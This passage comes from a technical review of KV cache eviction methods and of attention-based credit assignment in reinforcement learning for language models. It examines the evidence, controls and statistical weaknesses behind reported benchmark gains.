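If no value vector is longer than $V$, the change cannot be longer than $2\delta V$. Deleting tokens with 2 per cent of the attention therefore changes the output by at most 4 per cent of the longest value vector's length. *ForesightKV* (2026) uses a limit of this kind to justify keeping the tokens that will receive the most attention. But if $e$ and $k$ are nearly equal, the output hardly changes even when $\delta$ is large. So low attention from all later positions is fairly good evidence that deleting a token's cache entry will have little effect on a head's output, but high attention is much weaker evidence that the effect will be large.

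Deleting tokens can even improve results. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) argues that old tokens that are no longer useful dilute attention, and that removing them leaves more attention for the rest. A good result with a small cache may therefore come partly from deleting some tokens as well as from keeping others.

### Adding the value vectors

Because a head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe multiplied H2O's total by the size of that vector:

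$$I_s(t) = S_s(t) \times \lVert v_s \rVert_1$$

The size of a value vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A token with total attention of 0.8 and a value vector of size 10 scores 8, while one with total attention of 0.5 and a vector of size 20 scores 10. Attention sinks have tiny value vectors, so deleting tokens by the new score would remove them. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe therefore always keep the first few tokens.

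With half of the cache, the new score beat H2O's in 12 of 16 tasks on each of two models. The average gains were small:

| Model | H2O | H2O with value vectors | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 |

For Vicuna, two of the sixteen tasks account for about two thirds of the gain. On a question-answering task with LLaMA2, the correction helped H2O mainly when the cache was fairly large.

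Taking the lengths of value vectors into account does not always help. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that these lengths vary by a factor of up to 100, but after tests with and without them it concluded that attention alone was a reliable criterion. Value lengths did not help in the word replacements by Jin and colleagues either.

### Long solutions and endless loops

Eviction has to cope with much more change in a long solution than in a short answer, because the model may return to an early result thousands of tokens later. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, compared several rules on 495 competition problems from MATH-500, with solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. EpiKV is their own rule, so they were not neutral judges, but they ran all the rules on the same problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 69.9 without deletion:

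| Rule | Ranks tokens by | 512 entries | 1,024 entries | 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | Total attention so far | 56.6 | 66.7 | 71.9 |
| RaaS | How recently they were attended to | 64.8 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| LongFlow | Attention times value size | 44.0 | 62.4 | 70.1 |
| EpiKV | Attention from the latest 8 tokens, within segments | 66.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

With little memory, RaaS did clearly better than H2O, which fits the worry that H2O keeps tokens because of attention they received long ago. But RaaS could also have done better because it keeps the whole prompt, while H2O protects only the first four tokens and the most recent ones. LongFlow's poor result with 512 entries also doesn't show whether using value vectors helps, because LongFlow protects only recent tokens and its scoring would tend to delete the attention sinks.

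Kolawole and Smith then divided the errors into wrong answers and solutions that reached the length limit without an answer, usually because the model had begun to repeat itself. In one solution, the model reached the correct answer, 2220, restated it hundreds of times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1,024 entries, 124 solutions hit the limit under H2O, compared with 55 without deletion, but the number of finished wrong answers was almost the same (48 with H2O and 49 without deletion). With the Llama model, both kinds of error rose by eight. A loss of accuracy after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted tokens held a step of the argument, because the model may only have lost what it needed to stop.

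Part of H2O's apparent loss on Qwen may come from differences in how attention was implemented. The rules that use the attention maps ran on a different implementation from the rules that don't, and small rounding differences can change the rest of a solution. Even with 4,096 entries, when about three quarters of the solutions were too short to need any deletion, the rules that use the maps scored at most 73.9 per cent, while the others scored at least 77.6.

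Some programs renumber the surviving tokens consecutively after each deletion, and this choice can affect results even more than the ranking does. When Kolawole and Smith tested H2O with 512 cache entries, it solved 1 of 100 problems with renumbering and 61 when the tokens kept their original positions. Reports that H2O collapses on long reasoning may therefore be weak evidence about whether attention is a good guide to importance.

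### Predicting the attention a token will receive

The newer rules try to estimate future attention instead of adding up the past. *TriAttention* (2026) does this by using the way most current models represent position. They split queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the distance between them. Before this rotation, the queries of most heads point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so an average query $\bar{q}$ can stand in for the unknown future ones. The predicted score for a key $k$ at distance $\Delta$ is

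$$S(k, \Delta) = \sum_f \lVert \bar{q}_f \rVert\, \lVert k_f \rVert \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f)$$

where $f$ numbers the pairs, $\omega_f$ is the speed of rotation and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the average query and the key before rotation.

For example, if a single pair has lengths 2 and 3, a speed of 0.01 and an angle of −1.57, the predicted score is about 0 right next to the key and rises to 6 at a distance of 157 tokens. A rule based on the attention from the latest tokens would tend to delete this key just before the head attends to it. TriAttention averages the prediction over 17 future distances, from 1 to 65,536 tokens, and adds a term based on vector lengths for heads whose queries vary more.

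The predictions had an average correlation of only a little over 0.5 with the actual scores across the heads of three models. The predictions still made a large difference on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With Qwen3-8B and 2,048 cache entries, TriAttention solved 32.9 per cent, averaged over eight attempts per problem, but 21.2 per cent without the distance-based part of its score. SnapKV, which uses attention from a window of recent tokens, solved 20.0 per cent. *R-KV* (2025), which also uses recent attention but penalises redundant tokens, solved 17.5 per cent. With the full cache, the model solved 40.8 per cent.

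Another test made the model simulate a recursive search, which requires remembering intermediate states and returning to them later. R-KV's accuracy fell from about 61 per cent at a depth of 14 to 31 per cent at 16, while TriAttention remained about as accurate as the full cache up to a depth of 16. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the main ones do not include H2O.

The results support the idea behind FAI that attention from later text is a better guide than attention from the last few tokens. They also suggest that the horizon should be long, since raising the furthest predicted distance from 128 to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy from 41.7 to 48.8 per cent. Li and colleagues got their best training results with an upper horizon of 100, but the best horizon may differ between the two uses, because a cache has to keep everything that might be needed later, while FAI is meant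 to find the few tokens that matter most.

All these scores count only direct attention. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) instead passes importance from token to token along the attention weights, as in PageRank. It starts from scores that favour recent tokens, which is sensible because an ordinary random walk through a causal attention map always ends at the first token.

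### Comparing attention with measured influence

The accuracy figures don't show whether the tokens that receive the most attention are also the most influential. To test this directly, Kolawole and Smith overwrote a correct solution one 32-token window at a time, kept the rest of the reasoning and let the model write the answer again. They counted a window as important if the answer changed. In a solution that finds the number of divisors of 196, only 3 of 62 windows were important. One contained the plan and the other two contained the conclusion. Overwriting the factorisation did not change the answer, presumably because the later text repeated what followed from it.

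The rank correlation between H2O's total and this measure of importance was 0.05 on MATH-500, with a standard error of about 0.11, so it was indistinguishable from zero. A score based on how much the residual stream changes from one token to the next reached 0.14, but the difference may well be noise. The test is also coarse, because it gives all 32 tokens in a window the same label. About a third of the changed answers came from the filler that Kolawole and Smith used to overwrite the text, a token that normally tells the model to stop.

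Kai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning*, measure the effect of deletion more finely. Their Forward Influence is the average change in the model's predictions over a later stretch of text $C$ when token $i$ is missing from the cache:

$$I_C(i) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{n \in C} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_n \,\|\, p_n^{-i}\big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the model's prediction at position $n$ with the full cache, $p_n^{-i}$ is the prediction without token $i$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity measures token $i$'s influence in the strict sense, which is how much the model's predictions change when the token is removed.

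One deletion test used Llama 3.1 8B and the first 2,048 tokens of 100 scientific articles. The 1 per cent of tokens that received the most attention strongly affected the text just after them, but this effect faded quickly. The 1 per cent with the highest token entropy had much more influence on text up to 14,000 tokens later. This may be because a model can often reconstruct a predictable word from its surroundings, while a surprising name or number may appear in only one place.

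The attention in this comparison came only from the last layer and a window of recent tokens, whereas FAI uses heads that attend to distant tokens and averages over later text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FAI misses distant influence, but Forward Influence would be a good measure to test FAI against.

Kai and colleagues also built an eviction rule, InfoKV, that adds entropy to attention. It worked best with weights of 0.9 on attention and 0.1 on entropy, and worse with attention alone. On long reasoning problems with 40 per cent of the cache, it scored 52.5 per cent, compared with 51.1 for SnapKV and 54.2 for the full cache. Entropy therefore seems to add something that attention lacks, though the gain is small.

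### When the question comes after the deletion

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, spends the next hour planning a trip, and then asks what to order at a restaurant. The tokens mentioning the allergy may have received almost no attention before that question, so a rule based on past attention could delete them just before they are needed.

Standard tests can miss this failure. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) explains that they often put the whole conversation and the final question into one prompt and delete cached tokens afterwards. The question has then already attended to the fact it asks about, which helps the rule keep that fact. In real use, the rule deletes tokens before the question arrives, so it has to choose without that attention.

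*CriticalKV* (2025) includes a test in which the model has to retrieve strings from a long text over five turns, and the rule deletes tokens without advance access to the questions. The score was 52.2 with the full cache, about 42 with 60 per cent of it and below 20 with 40 per cent. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) reports that, under most earlier rules, the model could not reliably find several hidden facts when the text was compressed without the question. With the paper's own rule, performance stayed close to that of the full cache.

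*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (2026) found that when the question was hidden, Expected Attention, which estimates future attention by averaging over likely future queries, did worse than keeping only the start of the text and the most recent tokens. An average query may be a poor guide to an unusual question. *KVzip* (2025) avoids guessing the question by keeping the entries that the model needs to reconstruct the text.

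FAI uses attention from later text, but it has a related limit because it counts only attention from the continuation the model wrote. A fact that this continuation never uses gets a low score, even if the next question would depend on it entirely.

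## Training that gives more credit to attended tokens

Li and colleagues devised FAI and WAAD for training, so the main test of these metrics is whether a model learns more when high-scoring tokens get extra credit. A gain would show that the scores identify tokens worth training on, but not why training on them helps.

### Why every token gets the same credit

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the reward $r_i$ of each response with the rewards of the other responses to the same problem:

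$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when a response succeeds because of one good step, training reinforces its irrelevant preamble as much as that step. Over many responses, a phrase that makes no difference to the answer appears in both right and wrong ones, so its rewards and penalties tend to cancel. Uniform credit is therefore noisy rather than wrong on average, and giving more credit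 to better-chosen tokens might reduce the noise.

### Three rules for extra credit

Li and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1.5 at selected tokens and leave it unchanged elsewhere. In the example, a selected token in a correct response gets an advantage of 2.60 instead of 1.73, and one in an incorrect response gets −0.87 instead of −0.58. They use three rules to select the tokens.

The first rule is meant to find preplan tokens, and looks at how much WAAD changes from one token to the next:

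$$\Delta_t = \left| \text{WAAD}_t - \text{WAAD}_{t+1} \right|$$

The tokens with the largest changes in score from one token to the next get the bonus. For scores of 4.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 4.2, the changes are 2.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 3.7. The first token, at the peak, begins a phrase and has a large change, as intended. But the rule also rewards the ends of phrases. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so the fourth token, the last before the next peak, has an even larger change than the first.

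The second rule gives the bonus to the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest FAI.

The third rule starts from the same anchors but addresses a weakness of the second, which is that extra credit does little for anchors almost forced by the words just before them, like "25" after "20 + 5 =". The update to the chosen token's pre-softmax score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At a probability of 0.5, the bonus raises this factor from 0.5 to 0.75, but at 0.99 it raises it only from 0.01 to 0.015.

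Li and colleagues therefore pass a share $\alpha$ of the bonus back to the token that introduced the anchor if the anchor's own WAAD is low and a token one to three positions before it shows a large change in WAAD. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, the anchor's multiplier would be 1.3 and the introductory token's 1.2. Li and colleagues do not state the value of $\alpha$ or the two thresholds. The rule moves credit instead of adding it, so the total stays roughly the same as under the second rule.

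### The gains and the controls

The main tests used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained the models for 500 and 600 steps and averaged the scores on five collections of competition-style problems. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Maths, 4B, up to 8,192 tokens |
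|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Large WAAD change | 59.9 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| High FAI | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Combination | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

Giving the bonus to randomly selected tokens is an essential control because it also raises total credit. In mathematics it changed almost nothing, so the gains there depend on which tokens get the bonus. The Countdown test has 512 puzzles, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The combination's lead over GRPO is far larger than that, but FAI's lead over high entropy is not.

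The evidence for using attention looks weaker on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about arranging houses from a list of clues. GRPO scored 83.9 per cent, random selection 89.3, FAI 93.2 and the combination 93.5. The random control, which doesn't use attention, achieved more than half of the other two methods' gain over GRPO.

Rescaling the weights is one way to keep the total amount of credit from confusing the comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) did this for a method that gives more credit to rarer kinds of correct solution. The method kept 68 per cent of its gain when the average positive weight was held at GRPO's level. FAI multiplies the advantage of 40 per cent of the tokens by 1.5, which gives an average weight of 1.2, so the same check would only require dividing all the weights by 1.2.

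When the extra credit went to the lowest-ranked tokens instead, the 8B model scored below GRPO's average of 39.4. Rewarding the bottom 40 per cent of tokens gave an average of 33.1 when they were ranked by FAI, 37.6 by WAAD, and 32.5 by the combination. Li and colleagues describe training on the low-scoring tokens as ineffective. For the combination, they also gave the bonus to the top 60 per cent, and the average was 40.2. The top 60 and bottom 40 per cent together make up the whole response, so the 7.7-point difference between them is good evidence that the ranking is not arbitrary.

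But part of that difference may come from position. If the program gives the unscored last ten tokens of a response an FAI of zero, they are all in the bottom group. Extra weight on the end of a response might then do harm for reasons unrelated to attention.

FAI also has a peculiarity as a training weight, which is that it depends on what the model writes after the token. Suppose a word makes no difference to correctness, and half of the responses containing it are right, with an advantage of 1, and half wrong, with −1. If the word counts as an anchor in 60 per cent of the right responses but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, its average credit is

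$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.6) - 0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.1$$

Under uniform credit it would be zero. FAI credit would make training favour this word over alternatives without such a surplus, so it can change what the model learns on average as well as reduce noise.

### Single runs and chosen settings

Li and colleagues report neither the number of training runs behind each score nor any error bars. Their performance curves use a form of smoothing that follows the peaks:

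$$E_t = \alpha \max(x_t, E_{t-1}) + (1-\alpha)\,E_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest test score and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the share of credit above. The curve never falls, so an unstable run can look better than a steady one. For example, if a model's scores alternate between 38 and 42, the curve climbs towards 42, although the average is 40. They call the Countdown scores final accuracy, but do not say whether the mathematics averages are final scores or the last values on these curves.

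A single training run can give a misleading estimate of how much a method helps. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorCredit*, used a related method to train a model to estimate, among other things, a product's weight from pictures and text. Their credit rule reduced the relative error by 5.7 percentage points in the main comparison, which used one training run per method, but by 2.3 points when averaged over three runs per method.

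The best answer to this worry comes from the other models that the inventors of FAI trained. The combination beat random selection on all five:

| Model | GRPO | Random | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.5 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2 | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.3 | 47.2 | 49.3 |

If the choice of tokens made no difference, the chance of five wins in five would be 1 in 32. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

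The way Li and colleagues chose settings makes the size of the gain even more uncertain. They compared settings on the same five tests that they use for the main results, and do not mention a separate set of problems for tuning. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five settings were equally good and the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on average, which is more than the 1.1 points that FAI gains on the 4B model.

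Li and colleagues state on their conference poster that the settings are robust. This is fair for small changes to the formulas, since 12 of the 14 runs in their sweeps beat the baseline of 37.1 on the 4B model. The average ranged from 37.0 to 38.6 across windows in WAAD, and from 37.4 to 38.2 across upper horizons in FAI. Changing the lower horizon had a larger effect, with averages from 34.8 to 38.2.

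The claim does not hold for the choice of layers. The combination scored 39.2 with maps from the middle layers, but 35.1 with maps from all layers, 36.4 with the top third and 36.6 with the bottom third. The last three scores are below the baseline, which gives no extra credit. The middle layers, the only choice that beat it, are where the preplan-and-anchor pattern is weakest. Averaging over all heads instead of the selected groups also put all three rules slightly below the baseline, at 36.5 to 36.7.

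The result is also sensitive to the share of tokens that get the bonus. With the 8B model, the combination scored 40.6, 43.2, 40.2, 40.7 and 39.8 when the top 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent got it. Li and colleagues explain the drop after 40 per cent as dilution of the signal. Some dilution is plausible, but the top 60 per cent includes every token in the top 40, and moving to it lost three of the 3.8 points gained at 40 per cent. AMC23, one of the five tests, accounts for two fifths of that loss and half of the gap between the 20 and 40 per cent settings. I would expect a ranking of importance to produce a smoother curve, and chance may have added to the peak.

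FAI's lead over other credit methods is also small. On the 8B model, FAI scored 42.1, while CAPO, the best method in the comparison that doesn't use attention, scored 41.4. CAPO uses a language model to judge the individual steps. The average listed for another competitor, which selects tokens by their correlation with other tokens, is too low. The table gives it as 37.4, but the five scores beside it average 39.3.

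### Following attention to the answer

In a sequel from the same group, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, criticise the use of raw attention for credit. A token can receive a lot of attention from text that the model later discards, and FAI counts that attention in full. Their method, FlowTracer, counts only attention that leads to the answer. It averages the attention maps into one network of tokens, gives the answer a value of 1, and works backwards:

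$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} A_{k,i}\, h(k)$$

Here $A_{k,i}$ is the attention that position $k$ gives to position $i$, and $h(i)$ measures how much of what leaves $i$ can reach the answer. Suppose a token gets an attention weight of 0.3 from an abandoned calculation with $h = 0$, and 0.1 from a useful result with $h = 0.5$. Its own $h$ is then $0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer, dividing it at each token in proportion to the products $A_{k,i}h(k)$. The 40 per cent of tokens with the most flow get 1.5 times the credit.

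FlowTracer scored 39.4 on the 4B model and 43.4 on the 8B model, each 0.2 points above the earlier combination (39.2 and 43.2). The gain looks larger in FlowTracer's comparison, which leaves out the combination and, for attention, lists the earlier scores of the WAAD rule alone (38.6 and 41.3). FlowTracer leads the combination by more than a point only with longer responses (48.6 against 47.3). The GRPO scores on the 4B model are identical to those in the earlier paper, so FlowTracer is not an independent replication.

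Dong and colleagues also varied the multiplier on the 4B model, where GRPO scored 37.1:

| Multiplier for high-flow tokens | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 36.1 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 33.3 | 29.7 |

Halving the credit of the supposedly decisive tokens lowered the score by only 1.0 point, while doubling it lowered the score by 3.8. If most of the useful learning happened at these tokens, halving their credit would probably do more damage. The gain seems to require a moderate increase in credit for the right tokens, and only a narrow range of multipliers helps.

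### Other ways to turn attention into credit

*AnchorCredit* uses attention more narrowly, to find out what each sentence of the reasoning is about. The model reasons about a product and then gives its weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded. A program checks each answer separately. If only the answer about folding is right, GRPO may penalise the whole response, including the good reasoning about folding.

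To prevent this, Li, Xie and colleagues measure how much attention each output value gives to each sentence. If a sentence gets 0.006 from the weight value and 0.002 from each of the other two, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the sentence gets credit only for the weight. If the shares are nearly equal, it gets credit for the whole response. Measured against labels from another language model, this method matched sentences to attributes with an F1 score of 76.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 for keywords and 38.1 for gradients. The labels record which attribute a sentence is about, so these scores don't measure whether the sentence influenced the value.

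A third approach, CompPO, looks at rows of the attention map instead of columns. Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, train a critic, an added part of the model that estimates from an unfinished response how well it will turn out. Credit then passes backwards from token to token:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \kappa_t\, A_{t+1}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, meaning any reward plus the change in the critic's estimate, with the later estimate scaled by $\kappa_t$. The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all tokens, while $\kappa_t$ depends on how concentrated the attention at position $t$ is. $\kappa_t$ is about 0.2 if the position attends evenly to all earlier tokens and 0.8 if it attends to only one, so more credit passes back through tokens with concentrated attention.

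The CompPO experiments have better controls than those for FAI. Over five training runs each, CompPO averaged 61.4 per cent on held-out problems and GRPO averaged 53.8, and every CompPO run scored higher than every GRPO run. With the same critic but a fixed $\kappa$ of the same average size, the score was 56.4. Shuffling the values of $\kappa$, or making them depend only on position, also reduced performance. Attention patterns therefore contain information beyond position that is useful for training. But $\kappa$ reflects only how a token divides its own attention, so this result does not show that a score based on attention received would also be useful.

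### What else the ranking could be picking up

Token type may explain some of the gain from crediting attended tokens. Dong and colleagues split tokens into delimiters, such as punctuation and line breaks, and content words, then gave extra credit to the top 40 per cent by flow within each group. Training scored 38.8 with extra credit for delimiters alone and 37.6 with extra credit for content words alone, compared with 37.1 for GRPO and 39.4 for the full method. Crediting delimiters alone recovered about three quarters of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with the view that anchors are definitions and intermediate results, although the test used flow instead of FAI. The test also used flow to choose which delimiters to credit. If randomly chosen delimiters did equally well, a list of delimiters could replace the attention maps.

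Dong and colleagues have evidence that high-flow tokens affect the answer. They cut solutions off at a random point, blocked attention to 20 per cent of the earlier tokens and let the model continue. The answer changed in 45.9 per cent of cases when the blocked tokens were high-flow, 29.5 per cent when they were random and 14.9 per cent when they were low-flow. But high-flow tokens are often delimiters, which can act as sinks, and blocking a sink can disrupt a model regardless of what the sink contains.

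FAI may also help partly because its peaks tend to lie near uncertain choices, although it doesn't measure uncertainty directly. Credit has little effect on tokens that the model was almost certain to write, so any useful ranking has to favour places where it had a real choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because selecting tokens by entropy worked less well than FAI in mathematics. Entropy can be just as high when the model is choosing between two synonyms as when it is choosing between two methods.

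*CreditFilter* (2026) defines a quantity that separates the two. Its forking value is the variance, over the possible next tokens $a$, of the chance $s_a$ of ending with a correct answer:

$$\nu = \sum_a p_a\,(s_a - \bar{s})^2$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of token $a$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance of success. If the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the forking value is 0.04. For two synonyms it is zero, and for a "25" that the model was certain to write it is zero too, however much attention the "25" receives later. *CreditFilter* observes that none of the cheap proxies for a token's importance measures this effect on the chance of success, and itself falls back on a token's entropy rank within the response.

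It is not obvious that influential tokens should get more credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives less weight to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity, whereas Li and colleagues give more credit to anchors. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives heavily attended tokens more weight in the reward, but also keeps the trained model closer to the original on those tokens, because they are prone to over-optimisation.

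Direct measurements of influence could show what FAI contributes. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to identify causally important tokens, then checks how many of them each credit signal recovers. FAI could be checked the same way. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses such measurements for training. The model picks out the faulty step in a wrong solution and writes several new continuations from there, so that differences in the outcome reflect what it does at that step. This method beat GRPO but requires generating more text.

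The most informative experiment would be to shuffle the FAI scores among tokens of the same type with similar entropy and position, then train again. If the gain remained, it would not come from the attention tokens receive.
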